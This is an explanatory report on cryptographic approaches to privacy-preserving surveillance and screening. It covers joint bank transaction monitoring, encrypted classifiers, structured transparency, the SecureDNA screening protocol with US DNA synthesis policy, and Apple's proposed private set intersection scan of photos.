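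In the largest Dutch effort, five banks (ABN Amro, ING, Rabobank, Triodos and Volksbank) set up a company, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL), to look for suspicious patterns in their combined payments. According to NL Times' *Dutch banks want to team up to fight money laundering*, the banks processed about 10 billion transactions a year. Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020) reports that TMNL planned to start with all payments by companies that had Dutch accounts at the five banks, and expected its first alerts by June 2021. TMNL resembled the trusted intermediary that a multi-party cryptographic protocol replaces. Singapore's central bank also chose a trusted intermediary for COSMIC, its platform for banks to share information about money laundering.

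ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring* explains that TMNL's rules also required each bank to receive its alerts separately and decide alone whether to report a customer to the authorities. To comply with privacy law and avoid tipping off suspects, the banks would not tell TMNL what their investigations had found. This protected customers but made TMNL's success hard to measure. Showing a gain in detection would require comparing the confirmed cases found through TMNL with those each bank would have found alone, and TMNL did not know which of its alerts were correct. The volume of transactions was so large that wrongly flagging even one in a million would produce 10,000 false alerts a year.

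New EU law led the banks to wind down TMNL before anyone had established how useful it was. In February 2024, the Dutch newspaper *Financieel Dagblad* reported that the joint monitoring conflicted with the European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, according to Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*. That July, the banks decided to end TMNL's operations and look for a model that would work under the new law, as O'Donoghue (2024) reported in *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*. However, *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025), by the consultancy Projective Group, argues that the new rules appear to leave more room for partnerships that share data.

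A cryptographic version of TMNL would have avoided one large store of payment records, but it might not have avoided the legal problem. Lawmakers or courts would have to decide whether a bank that contributes encrypted data is sharing it, and whether banks may search millions of innocent customers' payments even if nobody sees those that don't match.

### False lists and revealing answers

Basic private set intersection doesn't check that list entries come from real records, so a bank could list people who aren't its customers and find out whether they bank with a rival. SEPIA's privacy peers can make this kind of probing harder by checking hidden inputs for duplicates and excessive weights, but they can't detect plausible made-up entries. Signatures from an independent source would offer stronger protection. For example, if phone companies signed each tower dump when they created it, an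 agency could not add a number later.

Signatures don't help when someone leaves a record out. A bank that wants to protect a valuable customer can omit that customer's account from its list, and the protocol will return no match.

Even when the lists are honest, the result can reveal private data, as the chemical firms' total did. Burkhart and colleagues leave participants to decide beforehand whether a result is safe to disclose. SEPIA can reveal the traffic's *entropy*, a single number that measures how evenly the traffic is spread, without revealing the full distribution.

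Repeating a computation adds to this risk. Frankle and colleagues warn that publishing court statistics very often could expose individual investigations to anyone who knew roughly when they took place. Adding random noise to each result works well for totals, but not for an intersection warrant, which has to produce an exact phone number.

A protocol also can't establish whether a search is justified. The procedure that finds a phone near three robbed banks could equally find one near three protest marches, and in Frankle's system an agency can prove that it followed a court order but not that the judge was right to issue it. Under their *openness principle*, Segal and colleagues want the law to require that any procedure using private information about people who are not under suspicion be public and unclassified, so that citizens can read and challenge it. Investigators could still keep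 the details of a particular case secret.

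## Arguments for and against surveillance that preserves privacy, 2015 to 2026

The searches described so far each began with a known crime or a known pattern of fraud. Some writers have made a broader case, that societies may one day need far more monitoring than they have now, and that cryptography could make it tolerable. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Future technology may allow individuals or small groups to do vast harm.
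2. Threats of punishment and controls on materials won't stop all of them, so somebody has to detect their preparations.
3. Conventional monitoring on that scale would destroy privacy and could entrench an authoritarian government.
4. Cryptography can separate learning about a threat from learning everything else.
5. It is therefore worth developing monitoring that makes this separation.

### The premise about harm

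The philosopher Bostrom (2019) made the fullest case for the first two premises in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He imagines a world in which anyone can build a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries. Censorship would fail because others would rediscover the method, and the ingredients would be everywhere. Deterrence would stop most people, but Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

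Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would help much. He estimates that halving the number of undeterrable people would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. For example, if devastating civilisation would take somewhere between one and a million attackers, with each tenfold step equally likely, the chance that 8,000 attackers would be enough is about 65% (log₁₀ 8,000 divided by 6). Halving the number to 4,000 lowers that chance only to about 60%.

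This leaves what Bostrom calls preventive policing, the ability to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an attack. In his illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until investigators need to see them. Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone, at $140 per person per year, would cost less than 1% of the world's output. This monitoring would not help against dangerous states, for which he proposes stronger global governance.

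Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of such a system, on the grounds that they are well known. He therefore claims only a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance, one that other reasons may outweigh.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critical essay, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development is not guaranteed. The first point barely weakens Bostrom's argument, which needs only a few such people. The second is a stronger objection, because societies might be able to avoid or delay the most dangerous inventions. Bostrom favours slowing them, but doubts that this would be enough for a danger that lasts. Nobody has shown that a technology as bad as his example is coming, so the premise is a better reason to study protective monitoring now than to install it.

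### Searching without reading

Garfinkel (2017), in a survey of new cryptographic technologies, described how a government might search private messages without reading them. The scheme came from Andrew Trask, a privacy researcher, and uses homomorphic encryption:

1. An agency trains a classifier, a program that estimates from someone's messages how likely it is that the person is committing a certain crime.
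2. An independent body tests the classifier and confirms that it does what the agency claims.
3. The agency encrypts the classifier's internal numbers and gives the result to companies that hold users' messages.
4. Each company runs the encrypted classifier on its users' data. The output is also encrypted, so the company learns neither how the classifier works nor whom it has flagged.
5. The agency decrypts the outputs and gets a list of people to investigate further, but never sees the other users' messages.

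In a 2018 talk, Garfinkel compared this kind of search to a bomb-sniffing dog. An accurate dog reveals only whether a bag contains a bomb, while an officer who opens the bag sees everything in it. The bag's owner can also see that the officer used a dog and hear whether it barked. Garfinkel argued more broadly that people debate how much privacy to give up for security when they could look for ways to give up less.

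The same method might help verify compliance with treaties. Cameras in a nuclear facility could feed an encrypted classifier that reports only misuse or tampering. Garfinkel called this a toy example, far from feasible at the time, and warned that proving a forbidden material is absent from an entire country would be much harder than proving that something exists.

He also acknowledged problems with searching messages. Homomorphic encryption was too slow for complex classifiers, and the agency might have to invade people's privacy to get training data. The public would have to trust the auditors. The companies would need to be able to read their users' messages, which end-to-end encryption (where only the sender and recipient hold the keys) prevents. Garfinkel (2021) still listed privacy-preserving surveillance among speculative predictions in *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*.

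Faster computers won't solve another of his problems, which is that the worst crimes are rare. Suppose that 100 people in a country of 100 million are planning a massacre, and a classifier detects 99 of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in 1,000 of those flagged would be guilty. The encryption would protect the other 99.9 million, but investigators would still have to look into the lives of the 100,000. The moral case for monitoring is strongest for these rare crimes, which are the subject of Bostrom's premise, but they are also the hardest to detect without flagging mostly innocent people.

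### Structured transparency

A search like this protects people only if someone controls what goes in, what comes out and who can change the rules. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues offered a general vocabulary for these controls in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). A system has *structured transparency* to the extent that it enforces predetermined rules about who may know what and when, and what they may do with it.

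According to Trask and colleagues, three problems make such rules hard to enforce. The *copy problem* is that someone who has received information can usually reuse it as they like. The *bundling problem* is that one fact often comes attached to others. A driving licence that proves someone's age to a doorman also shows their name and address, and nobody would accept a birth date cut out of the card. Societies often respond by appointing an overseer, which creates the *recursive oversight problem*. An overseer who has to see all the data could also misuse it, so someone has to oversee the overseer.

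The framework divides a solution into five properties, and the licence example illustrates all of them. Suppose a phone app tells the doorman whether the phone's owner is over 18.

| Property | What it requires in the age check |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | Neither the doorman nor the app's maker sees the birth date. |
| Output privacy | The doorman can't work out the birth date from the answers, for example by asking about 18, then 19, then 20. |
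| Input verification | The licensing authority has signed the birth date, so the owner can't invent one. |
| Output verification | A zero-knowledge proof shows that the app calculated the answer correctly from the signed date. |
| Flow governance | The doorman can't change the question to "Where do you live?" without the consent of whoever has a say in the matter. |

With paper documents, these properties conflict because the doorman has to see the card to trust it. Signatures and zero-knowledge proofs remove much of the conflict. They also offer a way to handle recursive oversight, since an auditor could run agreed tests on encrypted records and learn only the results. A small charity could then audit a large bank or a police force without becoming a new threat to the people whose records it checks.

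This reduces but doesn't eliminate the trust people must place in an auditor. Somebody still has to choose the tests and check the software, and an auditor who never sees the records can't notice a problem that nobody thought to test for. Trask and colleagues also concede that the copy problem has no complete solution, since the doorman can remember a face and an agency can keep its list of flagged people.

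Eric Drexler, who suggested the name "structured transparency", applied the idea to security threats in *Security without Dystopia*. In his sketch, AI systems inside a sealed environment search rich data for signs of an attack but can report only specific indications of a threat. Human investigators can then make a limited number of queries, each tied to a case. Strong evidence gives them access to more data, and several parties must approve sensitive steps with separate keys.

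The limit on queries, for example, can restrain even a dishonest agency. If investigators get 1,000 queries a year in a country of 10 million, and each covers one person, they can examine at most one person in 10,000 each year. But the limit is a setting that could be changed, and Drexler's design also requires very detailed information about everyone to be available in one protected environment. A later government that gained control of the keys would have access to all of it. Drexler acknowledges that large systems would be complex, would have more ways to fail, and would require their builders and operators to earn trust.

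### Cryptography and power

Trask and colleagues warn that precise control over information does not ensure that it is used well. A company could analyse people's online activity under perfect encryption and still use the results to manipulate them. They write that one has to ask "ideal for whom?" about any "ideal" flow of information.

In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, the cryptographer Rogaway (2015) argued that researchers in his field should ask whom their work helps and whom it harms. Edward Snowden had disclosed mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies two years earlier, and Rogaway was dismayed that most cryptographers thought this had little to do with them. "Cryptography rearranges power", he wrote, because it determines who can do what with which information. He therefore saw technical work as political even when researchers have no political aims. He considered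 the failure to address mass surveillance a failure of cryptography, and called on the field to develop better means of resisting it.

By this standard, the encrypted classifier looks worse than it does when judged only by the data it exposes. The agency sees less about each person but can now search everyone, and the people it searches gain no new control over it. A less intrusive search is also easier to defend in public, so governments might carry out searches they would otherwise not have dared to propose.

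Supporters reply that surveillance will happen anyway, so protocols should confine it. In the law article *Security Is Not Enough*, Monteiro (2026) traces this view to the designers of the intersection warrant. Which side is right depends largely on what a protocol replaces. In the bank robbery case, the FBI had already collected everyone's phone records, so an intersection warrant would have been a clear improvement. A classifier that runs on everyone's messages would mostly add a search that nobody conducts today, at least where end-to-end encryption prevents it.

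### When the search is secure

Monteiro's own argument is addressed to critics of surveillance. For decades, governments have asked for a way into encrypted phones and messages, and cryptographers have replied that any way in would also admit criminals and foreign spies. This reply made the debate about competing security risks instead of privacy against security. Monteiro thinks the reply was valuable, partly because officials find it hard to dismiss, but that critics who rely on it alone will have little to say if somebody designs a way in that only the police can use.

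Researchers have proposed ways to give the police limited access to encrypted data. In Stefan Savage's scheme, each phone holds a copy of its own unlocking key, which the police can obtain only by keeping the phone for a set time and getting the manufacturer's help. Wright and Varia proposed encryption that anyone could break by spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more up front and then between $1,000 and $1 million for each message. The expense would make the police choose their targets carefully, as they did when surveillance meant following people around. According to Monteiro, researchers on all sides agree that no existing proposal is ready for use on billions of phones.

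He argues that the security argument falls short even if the design is imperfect. Many critics of special access accept that the police may hack phones using existing flaws. More than 2,000 American agencies have bought tools for getting into phones, and this market gives sellers a reason to keep flaws secret from the manufacturers who could repair them. A law could ban these purchases and require Savage's scheme on every phone. If repairing the flaws removed more risk than the scheme added, people's data would be safer overall. Someone who equates privacy with security would then have to call the law an expansion of privacy, even though it would give the police a way into every phone.

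Monteiro finds the same gap in the response to Apple's abandoned plan to scan photos on its customers' phones. The critics' most basic objection, that the plan would search everyone all the time without suspicion, would remain even if the software had no flaws. Monteiro endorses none of the access schemes. His argument shows that critics need another principle, but he does not supply one or say what privacy is beyond security. He does suggest that the reach of a search, its constant operation and the intimacy of the device all matter. One candidate principle is that the state should have a reason to suspect people before it searches their belongings. Wright and Varia's scheme would at least make searching everyone unaffordable, but the encrypted classifier would violate this principle by design.

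### Changing the list

A system that searches for one thing can usually search for another. The encrypted classifier hides its test from the companies that run it, which helps stop criminals from evading it. But this secrecy would also let an agency replace a test for terrorism with a test for political dissent without the companies noticing.

Cryptography is a good defense against secret changes. The agency can publish a commitment to the version the auditors approved and attach a zero-knowledge proof to every search showing that the search used that version. In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel described work by Joshua Kroll showing that an agency can often prove in this way that it is following an approved procedure with certain fairness properties, without disclosing the procedure. If several independent bodies held the keys, the agency could not approve a new version alone.

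A change made openly is harder to prevent. If a legislature adds an offence to the list and orders the keyholders to agree, every proof will still be valid. The change would also take little work, because the companies would already be running the software on everyone's messages. Without such a system, a government that wants to search for dissent has to build one, which takes time and gives opponents a chance to object. Commitments and shared keys preserve some of this delay, but only while the keyholders are free to refuse.

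### Knowing that someone may be looking

Monitoring might also change how innocent people behave, an effect that lawyers call *chilling*. Someone who knows that software checks every message may avoid a lawful joke, a question about poisons or a radical political group. Encryption does not remove the reason for this caution, because the person still doesn't know what will trigger a flag. Intrusive policing might even radicalise some people and so create more attackers.

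Defenders of encrypted monitoring can reply that innocent people have less to fear from it than from a conventional system, because no human reads their messages if the test is narrow and accurate. A bomb-sniffing dog is also a narrow test, and few travellers change what they pack because of it.

The comparison works because everybody knows what the dog is looking for and it rarely barks without reason. A secret classifier for a rare crime has neither advantage. In the example above, an innocent person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being falsely flagged by a single check, and repeated checks could raise it. Heston, in *How Cryptography Could Enable Privacy-Preserving Surveillance* (2019), supports the idea but concedes that hiding the process would be harmful if the algorithm were biased or inaccurate. She expects better machine learning to reduce the problem. Publishing the categories and error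 rates would probably help too, but it would give attackers some guidance. Finding out how cautious people would remain would require comparing those who know they are under encrypted monitoring with those under conventional monitoring and those under none.

### Does refusing a check amount to a confession?

In 2026, one advocate of verification applied the argument to governments and companies instead. The advocate argued that institutions have legitimate secrets but no right to privacy. On this view, an institution has no honest reason to refuse a check that demonstrably protects those secrets, so refusing is a confession. The advocate's examples were a cloud company that claims not to train AI on its customers' data, a government that claims to monitor only people named in warrants, and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had not adopted a cryptographic proof of its reserves and collapsed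 in 2022 after spending its customers' deposits.

A reader replied that the first two claims are too large to prove in practice, because the witness for a zero-knowledge proof would have to include enormous amounts of data. The reader also doubted that anyone could write the statement in the form a proof requires. Proving an exchange's balances is far easier. The exchange puts all its customers' balances into a Merkle tree, publishes the root, and shows that it controls enough coins to cover the total. Each customer can check that their balance is included. If an exchange leaves out 100 customers and each has a 5% chance of checking, the chance that at least one notices is 99.4% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The proof can still miss debts to lenders who are not in the tree.

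Refusing a check is stronger evidence of rule-breaking when honest institutions rarely refuse. Suppose 10 of 100 institutions are breaking a rule, and 9 of those 10 refuse a check. If 30% of the 90 honest ones also refuse, because the check is expensive or they fear a leak, there are 36 refusals, and a quarter come from rule-breakers. If only 1% of the honest ones refuse, rule-breakers account for about 91% of refusals.

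The argument therefore depends mostly on the word "demonstrably". The advocate admitted that protecting the secrets can be a hard engineering problem, but also treated a state's refusal of a zero-knowledge warhead inspection as a confession that the warhead is a decoy. That goes too far, because an honest state has good reason to fear that a slightly misplaced warhead would expose part of its design. An exchange has a much weaker excuse for refusing to provide an easily produced proof when its competitors have already published theirs. Even so, its customers may want to ask why it refused before concluding that the money is gone.

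## Screening DNA orders against a secret list of hazards, 2019 to 2026

In the encrypted message search Garfinkel described, the companies running the test would not know what it was designed to detect. A system for screening synthetic DNA orders already works in much the same way.

A biologist who needs a gene can type its sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T, into a supplier's website, and the supplier makes the molecule and mails it. The same service could make parts of a dangerous virus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the American response to 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus showed that this was a practical concern. In the mid-2000s, private groups wrote screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily. Gammack describes the usual procedure from a supplier's point of view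 in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

Both the DNA order and the list of hazards it is checked against may need to stay secret. An order may contain an unpatented drug or enzyme, which its owner won't want to send to an outside screening service. The list is sensitive because it could tell an attacker what to make. According to the MIT Media Lab, many thousands of people have the skills to build a biological weapon, but they would also need to know what to make and obtain a physical copy of it. Adding a newly discovered threat to a public list would draw attention to it.

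Screening DNA orders takes cryptography when both the orders and the list of hazards must stay secret. Suppliers could download the list and check orders on their own computers if the list were public, or send every order to one central screener if the orders weren't confidential. In 2019, a team of life scientists, cryptographers and policy analysts formed to design a system that protects both. The SecureDNA Foundation launched this system, called SecureDNA, in late 2022, and it is free to use.

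### From an order to an answer

Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, had to reconstruct the protocol partly from its source code, because the written descriptions left out too much. For an ordinary order, it works like this:

1. The supplier's software cuts the order into short overlapping windows. With windows of 30 bases (letters), an order of 1,000 bases gives 971 of them: bases 1 to 30, 2 to 31, and so on.
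2. The software hashes each window to a number and raises that number to a random secret exponent. This step is called *blinding*.
3. It sends the blinded numbers to several *keyservers*. Each keyserver applies its own share of a secret key and returns the result.
4. The software combines the replies and removes its own exponent, which leaves a *keyed hash* of each window.
5. It sends the keyed hashes to a database server, which holds keyed hashes of the hazards, made with the same key. The server reports any matches.
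6. The supplier accepts or refuses the order.

Steps 2 to 4 compute an *oblivious pseudorandom function*. Its outputs look random to anyone without the key (pseudorandom), and the keyservers apply the key without seeing the input (oblivious). The supplier hashes the window *s*, raises the hash *H*(*s*) to a random exponent *r*, and sends the result, *H*(*s*)ʳ. The keyservers apply the key *k*, so the supplier obtains *H*(*s*)ʳᵏ and removes *r* to get *H*(*s*)ᵏ. The mathematics is the same as in private set intersection, except that the second exponent, *k*, belongs to neither the supplier nor the owner of the list.

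Because many genomes are published, a list hashed without a key would be as easy to guess as a list of hashed phone numbers. Using a key forces an attacker to query the keyservers for each guess, and they can count the queries.

Some laboratories have a good reason to order a listed sequence, for instance to develop a vaccine. Their biosafety officer can issue a signed token that lists the permitted sequences and identifies a small authentication device. The customer submits the token with a one-time code from the device, and the database server reports which matches the token covers. A token holder can pass on permission for some of the token's sequences to a colleague, but can't add new ones.

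### Splitting the key

If one server held the whole key, anyone who broke into it could test guesses without limit. SecureDNA therefore splits the key among several servers using *Shamir secret sharing*, which lets them use the key only when at least a set number of them work together.

Suppose there are three keyservers and any two can recover the key. The key is the height of a straight line at *x* = 0, and each server stores the height at a different nonzero value of *x*. Two points determine the line, but one point is compatible with every possible key. If the key is 7 and the line is 7 + 3*x*, calculated modulo 11, the heights at 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 2 and 5. The first two servers can recover the key by computing 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11.

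They never need to recover it, because the supplier can do the same calculation on their replies. The hashes in the table are numbers modulo 23, as in the earlier example of matching two lists.

| Step | Calculation modulo 23 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier hashes a window | | 3 |
| The supplier blinds it with the exponent 4 | 3⁴ | 12 |
| Server 1 applies its share, 10 | 12¹⁰ | 2 |
| Server 2 applies its share, 2 | 12² | 6 |
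| The supplier combines the replies | 2² ÷ 6 | 16 |
| The supplier removes the blinding | 16³ | 2 |

Dividing by 6 means multiplying by 4, because 6 × 4 = 24, which is 1 modulo 23. Raising to the power 3 undoes the power 4 because together they give the 12th power, which is the same as the first, since powers of the numbers used here repeat every 11 steps. The final 2 is the keyed hash. It equals 3⁷ modulo 23, the value that a single server with the whole key would have produced, and it was computed without revealing the 3 to either server.

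Raising the required number of servers, or *threshold*, protects the key better but makes the service easier to interrupt. With five servers and a threshold of three, two can be corrupt without exposing the key, and two can be offline without stopping the service. With a threshold of five, all five would have to be corrupt to expose the key, but any one failure would halt screening.

The keyservers could not read the orders even if they all colluded, because they receive only blinded numbers. The database server receives the keyed hashes with the blinding removed, so it can detect when the same window appears twice, but it can't test guesses about what the window contains. Breaking the secrecy of either the orders or the list therefore requires both the threshold number of keyservers and the database server's data.

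That guarantee holds only if nobody kept a copy of the whole key. Sherman and colleagues point out that the SecureDNA Foundation generates the key, issues the system's root certificates and releases its software. Splitting the key protects against a later break-in at one server, but suppliers and customers still have to trust the foundation and whoever decides what goes on the list.

### Exact and approximate matches

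Changing one base in a window gives an unrelated hash, so the database server can detect only exact matches. But a gene with a few altered bases may work just as well, and often makes exactly the same protein.

Conventional screening software handles this by *similarity search*, which scores how alike two sequences are. To compare an order of 1,000 bases with a virus of 30,000, the standard method fills in a table of 30 million cells, each of which depends on its neighbours. Ordinary computers can do this easily, and they use shortcuts to skip most of the cells. Secure multi-party computation could fill in the table using hidden data, but if each cell took ten secure multiplications, comparing one order with one virus would take 300 million. For the same order, SecureDNA would look up 971 hashes and compare them with all the hazards at once.

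SecureDNA partly makes up for the weakness of exact matching by adding altered versions of hazards to the list. It can't include them all, because a 30-base window has 90 variants with one changed base, 3,915 with two and 109,620 with three. The curators choose representative variants that should still work, and periodically replace them and rehash the database.

This is a second reason to keep the list secret. Suppose a hazard has ten listed windows or variants, and each independently has an even chance of matching some altered design. The design would avoid all ten only about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰). Someone who knew the ten entries would not have to rely on chance. A similarity search depends less on secrecy, because it covers everything near a known hazard.

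Neither method reliably detects a sequence that does the same job as a listed hazard but looks unfamiliar. An October 2025 study in *Science* found that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could evade suppliers' screening software in computer tests, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The study did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before it was published.

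### How well it works

The figures on SecureDNA's performance come from its developers. They tested it on 67 million base pairs of DNA made by suppliers in the United States, Europe and China, and say it can screen any order of at least 30 base pairs. Sherman and colleagues say it works in nearly real time, but they did not set out to measure its speed or its biological accuracy.

Coincidence should cause very few false alarms, by a rough calculation. There are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible windows of 30 bases. If the list had a billion entries, a random window would match one of them with a probability of about one in a billion, so 67 million random windows would produce about 0.06 matches. Much shorter windows would not work, because there are only about 1.07 billion sequences of 15 bases, and a list of a billion would flag nearly all of them.

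Real DNA isn't random, however, and harmless organisms share long stretches of it with dangerous relatives. If a window from a shared stretch is on the list, it will raise a false alarm every time a laboratory orders it. The false alarm rate depends mostly on how carefully the curators remove shared stretches from the list. If they remove too many, the list may miss real hazards.

In an outside security review, Sherman's team examined version 1.0.8 of the protocol, which has about 64,000 lines of code, using software that systematically searches for flaws in protocols. They did not break the cryptography. Their main finding was that the servers could not be sure which supplier they were talking to, although suppliers could authenticate the server. A corrupt server could exploit this to get around the limit on queries and learn parts of the hazard list.

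The researchers built a working demonstration but rated the risk as low. An attacker would first have to compromise part of the system, monitoring would probably reveal the extra queries, and the list would have limited value. Version 1.1.0 fixed the flaw with a protocol they had proposed.

They also found that the database server's answers weren't firmly tied to the queries. An attacker could have swapped one answer for another if a supplier reconnected in a certain way, but the software doesn't allow such reconnections. Version 1.1.0 added an optional mode in which the server signs a record of the query and its answer. The researchers had not studied this mode, but thought it could remove the weakness if implemented properly.

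The developers replied that their main defence against misuse was monitoring, with automatic alerts and human intervention. The monitoring may well be effective, but it relies on software that isn't public and that Sherman and colleagues did not see.

The two teams also disagreed about how much the list's secrecy matters. The developers said it was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. They said it mattered mainly for the few newly discovered ones. Sherman and colleagues thought the developers' highest priority was the privacy of orders, probably because suppliers would not adopt the system without it. But suppliers could have complete privacy by downloading the list and screening orders themselves, without keyservers. Sherman and colleagues observe that much simpler designs would be possible if the list didn't have to be secret. The case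 for SecureDNA's cryptography therefore depends on the need to keep the new hazards and the choice of variants secret, even though they make up a small part of what it screens for.

### Orders that nobody screens

The signed record in version 1.1.0 would let a supplier prove afterwards that it had screened a particular sequence, but not that it had made that sequence and no other. A dishonest supplier can still make something else, and a supplier that doesn't screen at all, even an honest one, leaves no record to check.

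Gammack calls the voluntary arrangement "largely an honor system". Many suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, whose members follow a common screening protocol. But screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may take orders from those that screen.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, and 90% of those would catch a given dangerous order. A buyer who picked a supplier at random would be caught 72% of the time, but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen would never be caught. This is why they also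 want policies and disclosures to leave bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through. That goal is hard to reconcile with public accountability, since customers and legislators might also want to know which suppliers those are.

Benchtop synthesisers print DNA inside a laboratory, so their users don't have to order it from a supplier. Sherman and colleagues put the price of a machine at less than $50,000. *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*, a report from the American think tank IFP, says the machines may become far more capable and accessible. It argues that modern cryptography can bring even *air-gapped* machines, which have no network connection, under central screening. For example, a machine could produce a blinded request, which its operator would carry to a connected computer, and start printing only after receiving a signed approval. The machine would not have to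 store the hazard list, which someone might extract. But the manufacturer would have to make the lock on the machine hard to remove, much as the designers of the seismic stations had to protect their sensors.

### What the law requires

In April 2024, the White House published a framework that required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed it. As ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records, an executive order of May 2025 told federal agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements:

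- Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.
- These suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more bases, using a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must keep records for at least eight years.
- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.
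- Violators can lose their funding at once and be barred from federal funding for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test both screeners and suppliers. These tests would provide the kind of independent evidence that SecureDNA's accuracy figures lack.

Verified screeners must also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. This requirement fits conventional screening better than cryptographic screening. SecureDNA's servers could report that a supplier's query had matched a hazard, but they never receive the full sequence, so the supplier would presumably have to provide it. A customer whose order raised a false alarm might then lose some of the secrecy the protocol was meant to protect.

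The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. In the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Kevin Esvelt of MIT, a founder of SecureDNA, welcomes the policy but criticises this gap. He also thinks the 50-base minimum leaves a way around screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many already in use, but doesn't require it.

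A law could cover private buyers. S. 3741, a Senate bill introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis providers screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a similar House bill, H.R. 10197. California has been considering its own version. Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter in favor, with signatories including Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and leaders of the American firms that make synthetic DNA.

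Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding rules in its Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve before they take effect. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the American market. Under the November policy, only suppliers that want to sell to federally funded laboratories have that incentive.

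## Scanning private photos for known abuse images, 2021 to 2026

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to screen its customers' private photos, partly on their own phones. The software would have compared every photo being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, with a secret list of known child sexual abuse images. DNA suppliers run a similar check on orders that customers choose to send them. Apple never launched the system, but it published the protocol, security proofs and a threat review.

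Apple wanted to learn nothing about photos that weren't on the list of known abuse images, and wanted users to learn nothing about the list except its size. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) met both aims with a variant of private set intersection. The phone sends one message per photo and never gets an answer, because answers would have let users test which images were on the list.

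### From a photo to a voucher

A resized copy of a listed image would not match under an ordinary hash function. Apple therefore used a *perceptual hash*, which is meant to give the same string for any two images that look the same. Its NeuralHash tolerates cropping, resizing and conversion to black and white. It can recognise copies of known images, but not new images.

The system would have worked like this:

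1. Child-safety organisations send Apple the hashes of abuse images, but not the images. Apple keeps only hashes that at least two organisations under different governments have submitted.
2. Apple raises each hash to a secret exponent, stores the results in a table and includes the table in the phone's operating system.
3. Before uploading a photo, the phone computes its NeuralHash, looks up the place in the table where a match would be, and derives a key from what it finds there.
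4. The phone encrypts a small copy of the photo with a key that belongs to the account. It adds one share of the account key, locks both with the key from step 3, and uploads the result as a *safety voucher*.
5. Apple's servers can unlock a voucher only if the photo matches. Each match gives them one share, and they need more than 30 to recover the account key and see the small copies of the matching photos.
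6. A second perceptual hash checks those copies, and then a person does. If the reviewer confirms that they show abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to a child-safety organisation.

Step 3 is unusual because the phone locks the voucher without knowing whether Apple can open it. In a small example modulo 23, Apple keeps the exponent 7 secret and publishes 2⁷, which is 13. A listed image has the hash 3, so its place in the table contains 3⁷, which is 2. The phone picks two random numbers, 4 and 5.

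| Step | Listed photo | Unlisted photo |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | 3 | 4 |
| Table entry | 2 | 2 |
| Phone sends hash⁴ × 2⁵ | 16 | 4 |
| Phone locks the voucher with entry⁴ × 13⁵ | 18 | 18 |
| Apple raises the number it received to the power 7 | 18 | 8 |

For the listed photo, both the table entry and the 13 are seventh powers of the numbers the phone used, so Apple gets the same key as the phone. For the unlisted photo, the table entry belongs to a different image, and Apple gets the wrong key. The phone can't tell the two cases apart because it doesn't know the exponent. It picks new random numbers for every photo.

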